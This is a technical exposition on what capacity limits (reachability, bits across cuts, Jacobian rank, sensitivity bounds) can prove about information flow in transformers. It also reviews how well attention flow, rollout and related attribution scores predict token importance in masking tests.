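The graphs include only features that are active on the prompt. In the film-review model, the unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) is at zero for "not good". A graph would show "not" raising the verdict but omit the unit that would cancel this effect if the next word were "bad". The software library *circuit-tracer* also lets researchers set features to any value and observe how the model's output changes. Turning on the feature for "bad" could activate the missing unit, provided the later features are not held fixed.

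## What can capacities still bound?

A capacity is an upper limit, so it can hold even in a network that does not conserve information. Four such limits hold for transformers. They concern whether a token can affect an output at all, how many bits of information the output can receive, how many independent directions it can move in, and how far it can move. Only the limit on distance uses attention weights, and it needs strong assumptions.

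### Which tokens can reach an output

A decoder's mask prevents the fifth token of a text from affecting the model's prediction at the fourth position, whatever the weights are. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) states the general rule that if no directed path leads from a token's stream to an output, changing that stream doesn't affect the output.

Depth also limits what can affect an output. The last layer reads the streams as the previous layer left them, so whatever it writes at earlier positions cannot affect the prediction at the final position. Some models also limit each head to a window of recent positions. If a head can read its own position and the three before it, information can move at most three positions per layer, so in a three-layer model an output depends on at most its own token and the nine before it.

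These limits still hold when information is copied, combined or rerouted, because all three can only happen along existing paths. But they show only whether information can reach a position, not how much of it can. In a decoder without attention windows, every token can reach every later position in a single layer, so these limits rarely rule anything out.

A small attention weight doesn't change the answer from yes to no. The softmax gives every readable position a positive weight, and even if that weight rounds to zero, the head has still scored the position. A different token there might have scored high, as A did in the earlier example with A and B. A graph for this purpose therefore needs an edge wherever a head could read, regardless of how much it reads on one input.

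### Bits across a cut

Capacities measured in bits do give a numerical limit. Let the source X be a token or a whole passage that varies at random while the rest of the text stays fixed, and let Y be one of the model's outputs. A cut is now a set C of activations such that every path from X to Y passes through at least one of them.

With the other tokens fixed, each activation beyond the cut depends only on activations in C, on other activations beyond the cut, and on values that X can't affect. Working forward from the cut, we find that Y is a function of C. Therefore

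I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; C) ≤ H(C) ≤ number of bits that store C.

The first step is the data processing inequality. The second holds because C's mutual information with any variable is at most C's entropy. The third holds because b bits of storage can take at most 2ᵇ different values, so their entropy is at most b bits.

The proof allows any function at any node, so it covers copying, exclusive-or and overwriting. It also covers which positions an attention head attends to, provided that the paths include those through queries and keys. The inequality still holds if the output involves random sampling, as long as the randomness doesn't depend on X.

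We fix the other tokens because they may reveal the source by themselves. From an output that depends on "Aires", we can guess that the previous word was "Buenos", even if nothing from that word's position reaches the output. Fixing the other tokens also makes the bound meaningful when the output depends on a combination of tokens. The film-review verdict carries no information about "not" while the second word varies, but it carries the whole bit once we fix that word.

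With capacities in bits, the maximum flow is a sound limit on the information an output can receive. Every reader can read a stream's full contents, so we put the capacity on the stream itself and leave its outgoing edges unlimited. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow then equals the storage of the smallest cut. If four positions copy one coin toss, a cut through the four copies has four times the storage needed, but a cut at the original gives a tighter limit. As before, the limit applies to each output separately.

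Suppose GPT-2 small uses 16 bits for each number. A token chosen at random from its vocabulary of 50,257 carries 15.6 bits.

| Cut | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One random token, before the model reads it | – | 15.6 |
| That position's keys and values in all 12 layers | 18,432 | 294,912 |
| The last position's final stream | 768 | 12,288 |
| The next token that the model chooses | – | at most 15.6 |

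For a single source token, the smallest cut is the token itself, so the only limit is that an output can't contain more information about the token than the token does. The activations have hundreds of times the capacity needed to carry that information.

The limit becomes informative when the source is a long text. The final stream can hold at most 12,288 bits, which is enough for about 787 random tokens at 15.6 bits each. A text of 1,024 random tokens, the most that GPT-2 accepts, carries about 15,992 bits, so at least 3,700 of them can't be in the final stream. Ordinary text is much more predictable, so it would need to be longer to exceed the limit. The limit doesn't apply to the injectivity theorem, which is about exact numbers with unlimited digits.

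The last position's stream becomes a cut only after the last layer's attention has written to it, so the figure of 787 tokens doesn't apply to that stream in the middle of the network. Before then, later layers can still bring in information from other positions, so a cut in the middle must include those positions' streams too.

We can also cut a text between an earlier and a later part. In a decoder, information from the earlier part reaches the later part only through the earlier positions' keys and values, which the computer keeps in memory. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) proves that for a form of attention that weighs pairs of positions, this memory must grow in proportion to n × d, where n is the number of tokens and d the length of their vectors. In the proof, Alice encodes a table of bits in the earlier text, and Bob can choose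 a query whose result reveals any entry, so the memory Alice passes to him must hold the whole table.

Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and keep only a state of fixed size, so that state is a cut between past and future. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, compared recurrent networks with transformers on a task in which each token holds a vector and a list of q positions. For each token, the model must average the vectors at the listed positions. A recurrent network needs a state whose size grows in proportion to the length of the text. One attention head can do the task with vectors whose length grows roughly in proportion to q and only with the logarithm of the text's length.

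The head has its own bottleneck, though, because its query is the only way the list of positions can influence where the head attends. Sanford and colleagues prove that the number of bits in the query must be at least proportional to q. An attention graph has no edge for this information.

### Where a single layer runs out of room

A cut can also show that a layer is too small for a task. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) considered prompts that list n facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and n such as "Helen is a doctor", then ask for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires function composition, which means looking up the result from one table in another.

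Their theorem concerns one attention layer with H heads, value vectors of length d, and p bits per number. If

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

then the layer can't answer every such question correctly at the position that holds "John".

The proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye has the table of professions, Grace has the table of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace may also see the question, but they can't see each other's table, and both can send messages only to Xavier.

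A head's output at "John" is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its exponentiated score, divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores. Both sums split into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's. Faye can compute her parts alone, because in the first layer her tokens' keys and values don't depend on Grace's table. For each head she sends Xavier one vector of length d and one number, which comes to H(d + 1)p bits in all. Grace does the same, and Xavier adds his own parts and divides.

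Xavier's task is easier if Grace tells him directly that John's mother is Helen, but he still needs Helen's profession, and Faye didn't know he would ask about Helen. If professions are numbered from 1 to n, there are nⁿ possible tables, and telling them all apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye's message is shorter than that, she must send the same message for at least two different tables. Those tables list different professions for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't know which profession is right.

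The answer takes only log₂ n bits, about 10 for a thousand professions, so the cut has ample room for it. But the professions have to pass through the cut before information about which one matters is available there. Peng and colleagues point out that even a single lookup can fail this way. If a prompt lists birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", the last token's query in the first layer doesn't yet contain "Einstein".

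The proof also doesn't treat the attention weights as fixed. The extra number that Faye sends for each head is her tokens' share of the softmax denominator, which Xavier needs to work out how much weight they get. The limit doesn't grow with the number of tokens she holds, because the head adds their vectors together. The attention graph has a separate edge for each token, but all these edges share the same H(d + 1)p bits.

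GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer with value vectors of length 64, so at 16 bits per number Faye sends 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. The theorem then applies once n, the number of entries in each table, reaches 1,218. Even if each fact took only one token, a prompt with tables this large would have more than 2,400 tokens, over twice what GPT-2 accepts. Peng and colleagues prove that if Faye's message is R bits too short, the layer errs on at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of random cases. This guaranteed error rate is tiny just above the threshold and about 14% when n is 2,000.

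The true limit is probably much lower, because the proof lets Faye encode her table in any way, while a real head can send only a weighted sum. Peng and colleagues consider this gap typical of such proofs, which tend to overestimate what the machine can do.

Researchers have found several other tasks on which one layer runs out of room:

- Sanford and colleagues asked a layer to find, for each number in a list, whether two others bring the sum to a multiple of a given M. The layer's heads × vector length × precision must grow almost in proportion to the length of the list. If only one other number is needed, a single head with vectors of length 3 is enough.
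- *Every Bit Counts* (2026) considers one head with value vectors of length 1 that tests whether two strings of m bits are equal. The cut carries 2p bits and the task requires m, so the head fails if each number has fewer than m/2 bits.
- *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar limit for finding the one place that an arrow leads to from a given point. With M arrows in the prompt, the bits that one layer can pass must grow in proportion to M.

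Sanford and colleagues don't expect their three-number task to matter much in practice. A language model that has to connect a subject, a verb and an object usually has hints, such as how close together the words are. When the other two numbers are always next to each other, a two-layer model can do the task efficiently. The first layer adds each pair of neighbours, and the second searches those sums.

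### Several layers

A second layer also removes the obstacle in Peng and colleagues' proof. The first layer can bring "Helen" to the question's position, and the second can then look up Helen's profession. Faye no longer has to send her whole table, because the second layer's query to her tokens already specifies Helen.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for multi-layer decoders that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of L lookups. The input lists the tables in reverse order of use, largest first, and ends with a token that helps choose the entry in most steps. The causal mask therefore blocks information about which entries will matter from reaching each table's positions.

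An L-layer decoder cannot compute such a chain if H × d × p is at most n^(1/16ᴸ), where n is the length of the text. A decoder with L + 1 layers can compute it with a width that grows only as a power of log n.

One cut isn't enough to prove this, because positions exchange information again in every layer. Chen and colleagues instead treat each layer as a round of messages between people who hold successive parts of the text. After each round, they find a large set of possible tables that would all have produced the same messages so far. If such a set remains after the last round, the final position produces the same output for every table in it, even though the tables require different answers.

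The exponent makes the result very weak for any model of realistic size. At GPT-2 small's width, H × d × p is 12,288. The theorem applies to two layers of this width only if the text has at least 12,288²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than a thousand digits. It shows how the required width grows as texts get longer, but it doesn't predict that a particular model will fail.

Chen and colleagues also show that the task is easier for an encoder, which has no mask and needs only about log L layers. A single-layer decoder can do it too if it writes each intermediate result as a new token, a technique known as chain of thought. Each written token carries few bits, but later positions can use it to form a more specific query. Peng and colleagues had shown that when one layer must apply a function repeatedly, the number of written tokens has to grow at least with the square root of n/(Hdp), where n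 is the size of the function's table.

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these limits to other forms of attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation because it summarises all earlier text in a state of fixed size. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, a linear layer's state would have 798,720 bits, as much as the keys and values of about 33 positions in an ordinary layer. However long the text is, the layer can pass no more than that many bits from one position to the next.

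Ye and colleagues prove that, for long enough texts, L − 1 ordinary layers can't complete a chain of L lookups, even if each is followed by 2^(3L²) linear layers. For a chain of two lookups, that is one ordinary layer and 4,096 linear ones. They also prove that when attention compresses blocks of B tokens into single vectors, one layer may need a width proportional to B for a task that ordinary attention solves with vectors of length 3.

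A more powerful kind of attention raises the limit without removing it. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves that one layer of standard attention can't compose two functions if its size grows more slowly than every power of n. *Poly-attention* (2026) shows that one layer of Strassen attention, which weighs combinations of positions instead of single ones, would need nearly n heads to compose three functions.

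In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) use the product H × d × p to measure how much information a layer communicates. They adapt Chen and colleagues' task into a function that a shallow quantum circuit can compute but a decoder with a fixed number of layers can't, unless its width grows as a power of the input's length.

These theorems don't by themselves explain why language models make mistakes in multi-step reasoning. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that limits on one layer don't show how many layers a longer chain needs, and that researchers have proved limits for several layers only by restricting the attention patterns or using a more complex task. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026), which proves limits for a family of recurrent models, adds that a limit on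 looking up explicit tables applies to another task only if we can translate the tables into that task without making the input much longer or changing its order. We don't have such a translation for most questions that people ask a language model.

### Independent directions

A limit in bits disappears if numbers can have unlimited digits, because a single number could then store a whole text. Counting coordinates gives a limit that doesn't depend on precision.

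The Jacobian of an output with respect to a source is a matrix with a row for each number in the output and a column for each number in the source. Each entry is the rate at which that output number changes with that source number. The matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the source can move the output.

Suppose that the source X affects the output Y only through a cut C with k numbers. By the chain rule,

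∂Y/∂X = (∂Y/∂C)(∂C/∂X).

The first matrix on the right has k columns and the second has k rows, so their product has rank at most k. This bound holds wherever the slopes exist, and it covers any effect on the attention weights.

GPT-2 small computes its 50,257 logits from a final stream of 768 numbers. Its input can have up to 1,024 positions with 768 numbers each, or 786,432 numbers in all, but small changes to the input can move the logits in at most 768 independent directions.

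A cut through one head gives a tighter limit. Suppose that in a one-layer model, only one head can carry anything from token 1 to the last position. Token 1's embedding can change in 768 independent directions, but the head outputs only 64 numbers, so to a first approximation, at least 704 of those directions have no effect on the last position. With several layers, we would have to include every other route from token 1, which usually raises the limit to the full 768.

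The same algebra works for the butterfly network, with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Receiver 1 gets x and x ⊕ y, written as the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The rows are independent, so their matrix has rank 2 and the receiver can recover both bits. If both signals had to cross a single one-bit link, every row beyond it would be a multiple of one row, and the rank would be at most 1.

A direction in which the output barely moves adds as much to the rank as one in which it moves a lot. Rank also describes only the effects of small changes to the input. For example, an MLP unit that computes max(0, x − 1) has zero slope at x = 0, so its rank there is zero, but increasing x from 0 to 3 increases the output from 0 to 2. Replacing one token with another is usually a large change like this.

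For larger changes in exact arithmetic, researchers need a different measure. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) uses the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which a family of functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The paper proves limits for one-layer transformers with unlimited digits on two known tasks, one of which is function composition. So Peng and colleagues' task would remain hard for one layer even if their cut could carry unlimited bits.

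### How far an output can move

Attention flow gives an upper bound on a token's influence on an output in a simplified transformer that has only attention layers, with frozen attention and no normalisation. Influence here means the greatest distance that the final stream moves per unit of small change in the token's embedding.

Let W be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads. Let g be a number large enough that, for any vector at position j, the heads' combined addition to position i is at most g × Wᵢⱼ times as long as that vector. One safe choice for g is the number of heads times the largest factor by which any head's value and output matrices can stretch a vector.

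A small change at position j then reaches position i in two ways. If i and j are the same position, the residual connection passes the change on at full size. The heads add at most g × Wᵢⱼ. With I for the identity matrix and A = 0.5W + 0.5I for the attention graph's capacities, the total is at most

Iᵢⱼ + g × Wᵢⱼ ≤ max(1, g) × (Iᵢⱼ + Wᵢⱼ) = 2 max(1, g) × Aᵢⱼ.

By the chain rule, the effect through several layers is a sum over all paths, with one factor from each layer. The products of the A's, summed over paths, are the rollout score. Since rollout never exceeds attention flow, a model with L layers satisfies

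influence ≤ (2 max(1, g))ᴸ × rollout ≤ (2 max(1, g))ᴸ × flow.

If g is 1 and the model has 12 layers, the factor is 2¹², or 4,096. This corrects for the halving of the stream in A, which a real residual connection doesn't do.

Suppose the last position of a text puts all its attention on token 1 in each of 12 layers. The causal mask prevents any other position from attending to the last token, so its content reaches the output only through the residual connection, and its influence is exactly 1. Its rollout score is 0.5¹², or 1/4,096, which gives a ceiling of 1, equal to the actual influence. The flow from the last token is 0.5, the smallest capacity on its path, which gives a ceiling of 2,048.

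The flow from token 1 is 1, so its ceiling is 4,096. If every head's value matrix were zero, token 1 would have no influence on the last position, but its ceiling would stay at 4,096 because max(1, g) can't fall below 1. Both ceilings would be valid, but token 1 would have no influence despite having twice the flow of the last token.

In this model, a token's flow would have to be less than 0.0000025 to guarantee an influence below 0.01. With 80 layers and g = 1, the factor exceeds 10²⁴. With 12 layers and g = 3, it would exceed two billion.

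We can get a much better ceiling without halving the weights. If we give the residual connection a weight of 1 and the heads a weight of gW, and add up the products of the weights along all paths, the ceilings for all tokens sum to at most (1 + g)ᴸ. This is about 3.1 for g = 0.1 and 12 layers. For g = 0, the ceiling on token 1 drops to zero, as it should. But this method multiplies weights along paths, as rollout does, and doesn't require a maximum flow.

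Published bounds on sensitivity have this product form too. Barbero and colleagues proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that, under simplifying assumptions, the sum of weighted attention paths limits a decoder's sensitivity to a token. They note that the last token has only one path, so attention preserves it only if the last position keeps a large weight on itself in every layer. They extend the bound to several heads in a later paper on attention sinks.

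*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) contains the closest published match to the inequality above. It bounds the last position's sensitivity to a token by a constant times one entry in the product of the layers' mixing matrices. The constant accounts for MLPs and normalisation. Each layer's MLP contributes a factor of 1 + s/d, where s is the most the MLP can stretch a change and d is the divisor used in normalisation. If s and d were equal in all 12 layers, the MLPs alone would multiply the bound by another 2¹², or 4,096.

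All these bounds hold the attention weights fixed or treat them as independent of the streams. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), which bounds the sensitivity between any two layers, acknowledges that real attention weights depend on the tokens' representations. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) separates the effect that passes through the values, with the weights fixed, from the effect that passes through the weights, with the values fixed. The limit on the second effect grows with the square of the size of the inputs, so no single constant covers inputs of every size.

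Even a bound that included both pathways would cover only small changes around one input. In the example with A and B, token B has a flow of about 0.00002 in a single layer. With g = 1, the inequality correctly limits B's influence in the frozen model to about 0.00005. Replacing B with A in the real model changes the attention weight, so that limit no longer applies.

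## How well do flow scores predict which tokens matter?

Attention flow usually puts too high an upper bound on a token's influence to rule anything out, but it could still rank tokens in roughly the right order. Researchers test this by checking whether removing high-flow tokens from the input changes the prediction most. In one small model, attention flow did much better on this test than the last layer's raw attention weights. Results for larger models are more mixed, and the biggest reported gains come from methods that also use gradients.

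### One token at a time

Abnar and Zuidema ran their main test on the six-layer model that predicts with 96% accuracy whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. For each of 2,000 test sentences, they computed the rank correlation between these effects and the tokens' scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree exactly, about 0 if unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

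At the last layer, the average correlation was 0.70 for flow, 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. The correlations varied a lot between sentences, with reported spreads of ±0.22, ±0.24 and ±0.39 respectively. With 2,000 sentences, chance can't explain the gap between flow and raw attention, but the 0.01 difference between flow and rollout means little.

Flow and rollout use the same graph here, so this comparison isolates the effect of computing a maximum flow instead of multiplying weights. Flow led rollout by 0.70 to 0.51 at the third layer, but that advantage was gone by the last layer, which the model uses to make its prediction. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead of blanking out tokens, flow still led at the last layer, with 0.61 against 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention.

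Raw attention in the first layer, where each weight still refers to a single input token, had a correlation of 0.69 with the blanking results. This is almost as high as the correlation for flow at the last layer, but you would have to know in advance which layer to use.

The residual step lowers this first-layer correlation from 0.69 to 0.32. It halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the weight that the extra prediction token puts on itself, so it can move that token up the attention ranking but can't reorder the others. If that token ranked last by both measures before the step and first by attention afterwards, the correlation would fall by exactly 6/(n + 1) in a text of n tokens, or 0.375 if n is 15. This one token, which has no content of its own, could therefore account for the whole drop.

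Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, tuned to classify sentiment. On 100 sentences, the average correlations with gradients at the last layer were 0.14 for flow, 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, each with a spread of about 0.2. With so few sentences, the differences could be due to chance, and none of the three methods predicted the gradients well. Gradients are an imperfect standard, since they measure only the effect of very small changes to a token.

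### Gradients or maximum flow?

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested flow scores on five text classification datasets. Four contain reviews labelled positive or negative, and the fifth, AG News, contains news stories sorted by topic. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens in each text, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the resulting drops in the probability of the model's original prediction. A larger average drop means the scores were better at identifying the tokens that mattered to the prediction.

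| Dataset | Raw attention | Plain flow | Gradients without flow (AttGrads) | Flow with attention × gradient | Best method without flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.313 | 0.337 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.423 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.419 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.398 | 0.396 |

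"Plain flow" is a variant of the 2020 method that uses the log barrier, sends one joint flow to all the output positions and leaves out the residual step. It beat raw attention on four datasets but did worse than raw attention on IMDB, a set of film reviews. Rollout scored 0.354 on IMDB, higher than plain flow, but scored lower than plain flow on every other dataset.

The two flow columns differ only in their capacities, so comparing them shows what gradients add to a flow method. The improvement ranges from 0.03 on Yelp to 0.185 on IMDB.

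It is harder to say what the maximum flow adds. Testing this would require combining the same products of attention and gradient without it, for example by multiplying the layers' matrices as rollout does. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht don't report such a test. The nearest comparison is with AttGrads, which uses the gradients of attention weights without a flow. The full flow method beat AttGrads by only 0.006 on Yelp and 0.020 on Amazon, but by 0.050 on AG News, 0.060 on SST2 and 0.161 on IMDB. Some of this improvement may come from the maximum flow, but the two methods could also differ in how they combine layers and positions.

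On IMDB, neither plain flow nor AttGrads did much better than raw attention, so the jump to 0.498 would have to come from combining the two or from some other difference between the methods. In an appendix, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report the model's average accuracy after masking, where lower is better. On IMDB, accuracy was 47% for the full flow method, far below the 67% for raw attention, 68% for plain flow and 75% for AttGrads. But the full method hardly beat AttCAT (48%), which had the best IMDB score of the methods without flow in the table above. On Amazon, AttCAT lowered accuracy to 62%, and the full flow method lowered it to 67%.

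Yelp is the exception by the main measure too. AttCAT and PartialLRP, a relevance method, both scored higher there than the full flow method. A significance test favoured the full flow method on the other four datasets but not on Yelp. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in the reviews caused this, but they didn't test it.

They also masked the lowest-scoring tokens first, which should lower the probability only slightly. On SST2, it fell by 0.084 for the full method, 0.184 for raw attention and 0.199 for plain flow, so plain flow was slightly worse than raw attention at finding unimportant tokens. On IMDB, plain flow was better, with a drop of 0.061 compared with 0.151 for raw attention. Plain flow's Amazon figures are identical in the two masking tests, probably because of a copying error.

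### Scores that are nearly even

*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) tested attention flow independently by running the masking test in reverse. The test gave a tuned BERT model the most important tokens first and measured how quickly the probability of the correct label rose. The two tasks were judging sentiment and identifying relations in Wikipedia sentences.

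Flow scores from BERT, RoBERTa and T5 performed about equally. Relevance scores from two much smaller networks, trained separately on each task, were better guides to BERT's predictions than any of the flow scores. On the relation task, even the time human readers spent looking at each word ranked the words better than flow scores did.

Brandl and colleagues suggest that flow does worse because it spreads importance too evenly. They treated each sentence's scores as shares of one total and calculated their entropy. Flow's entropy averaged about 3.6 bits, compared with 4.09 for perfectly even scores, which is like spreading importance evenly over 12 tokens instead of 17. The small networks' scores had between 1.8 and 3.0 bits. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht likewise found that plain flow was almost uniform on their example sentence. Long chains of minimums tend to even out the scores, as in the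 four-layer example where both tokens had a flow of 1.0.

The same study found that flow matched human reading times better than last-layer attention did, but this doesn't show which words BERT relied on.

### Tests on text generators

Published masking tests of maximum flow on decoder-only language models are hard to find, and the computation required is one likely reason. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) notes that gradient and attention-flow methods scale poorly, which is a problem for models that produce thousands of tokens per answer. Another obstacle is that uncorrected attention flow ranked tokens from first to last in almost every prompt Jin and colleagues tested. Such a ranking can predict importance only if earlier tokens happen to matter more.

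Rollout also has problems in these models. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout scores for six models, including versions of Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The scores concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, as we would expect from attention sinks, and looked much the same for different sentences.

The closest available tests use FlowTracer, which balances the flow at every token by reweighting the edges but doesn't compute a maximum flow. *How Does Reasoning Flow* reports an experiment with Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. The researchers blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model regenerate its answer. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the highest flow, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked those with the lowest flow.

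FlowTracer's scores predict something about these answers, but the experiment doesn't compare them with raw attention or rollout. The high-flow tokens were also typically punctuation, line breaks, variable names and mathematical operators, and blocking an operator could easily change an answer regardless of its flow score. A fairer comparison would block high-flow and low-flow tokens of the same kinds.

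Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, compared FlowTracer with other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They kept the model's original response fixed, blurred parts of the image and replaced words of the question with padding tokens. They then measured how much of the response's likelihood remained as they removed the highest-scoring tokens first, and how much returned as they restored them in the same order. Averaging their results over the six benchmarks gives:

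| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FlowTracer | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| Attention rollout | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| Information flow routes | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| AttnLRP | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| VTRACE | 0.614 | 0.182 |

FlowTracer did better than rollout when Yuan and colleagues removed tokens and slightly worse when they restored them. AttnLRP, the relevance method of Achtibat and colleagues, beat FlowTracer and rollout on both measures. Requiring the flow to balance therefore gave no consistent advantage in these tests.

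VTRACE is the researchers' own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. VTRACE measures how well each weighted value vector aligns with the update it contributes to. It then multiplies these scores along each path from token to token, as rollout does, and adds up the products. Without the indirect paths, its score for restoring tokens fell from 0.610 to 0.470. This is good evidence that indirect paths matter, but VTRACE has no capacities or conservation rule.

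Other work suggests that averaging over heads is a large part of the problem. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) keeps each head's attention weights separate and uses ablation results to learn how much each head should count. This method predicted the effects of removing tokens about as well as methods that run many ablations for every new text. Attention weights can therefore usefully predict which tokens matter without a flow calculation, at least when the importance given to each head is learned from the kind of effect being predicted.

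### What a masking test measures

A method that does well on one test of token importance may do badly on another. Suppose a review contains the word "terrible" twice, and a classifier gives a 90% probability of a negative verdict if either copy is present and 50% if both are missing. Abnar and Zuidema's test blanks one token at a time, which has no effect for either copy, so it would penalise a method that ranked both copies first. The same method would do well on Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's test, which masks the top tokens together and so lowers the probability by 40 points.

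Masking several tokens at once reduces this problem but produces texts unlike the model's usual inputs. Five of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's nine masking levels remove at least half the tokens. The prediction may then change because the text is unusual rather than because a particular token is missing. Later components may also compensate for a missing token, as they do for a missing attention head.

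*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that differences in the scale and density of attribution scores can also affect comparisons between methods. If a test masked every token that scored at least half as much as the top one, it would mask most of the text when flow scores were nearly even, but only a few words for a method with more concentrated scores. Masking a fixed percentage of tokens avoids this.

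Tests based on fixed percentages or rank correlations use only the ranking of the tokens by score. For example, squaring flows of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The test results stay the same, although the first token now has nine times the score of the last instead of three times.

Yuan and colleagues also used a measure that takes the size of the scores into account. If the tokens restored so far hold 30% of the total score but bring back 80% of the response, the measure subtracts the difference, 0.5, as a penalty. For responses with correct answers, the best existing method scored 0.581 on order alone, and the best score with the penalty was 0.381. The penalty can only lower a score, but a drop of 0.2 suggests that the sizes of the scores matched the tokens' effects rather poorly.

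Tests of this kind don't check the route that a flow takes through the network, because two flows can give every input token the same score but pass through different positions in between. A ranking can also predict a model's behaviour without using any information from inside the model. On the relation task, human reading times predicted BERT's behaviour better than BERT's own attention flow did. To check a route, researchers have to intervene on the connections along it.
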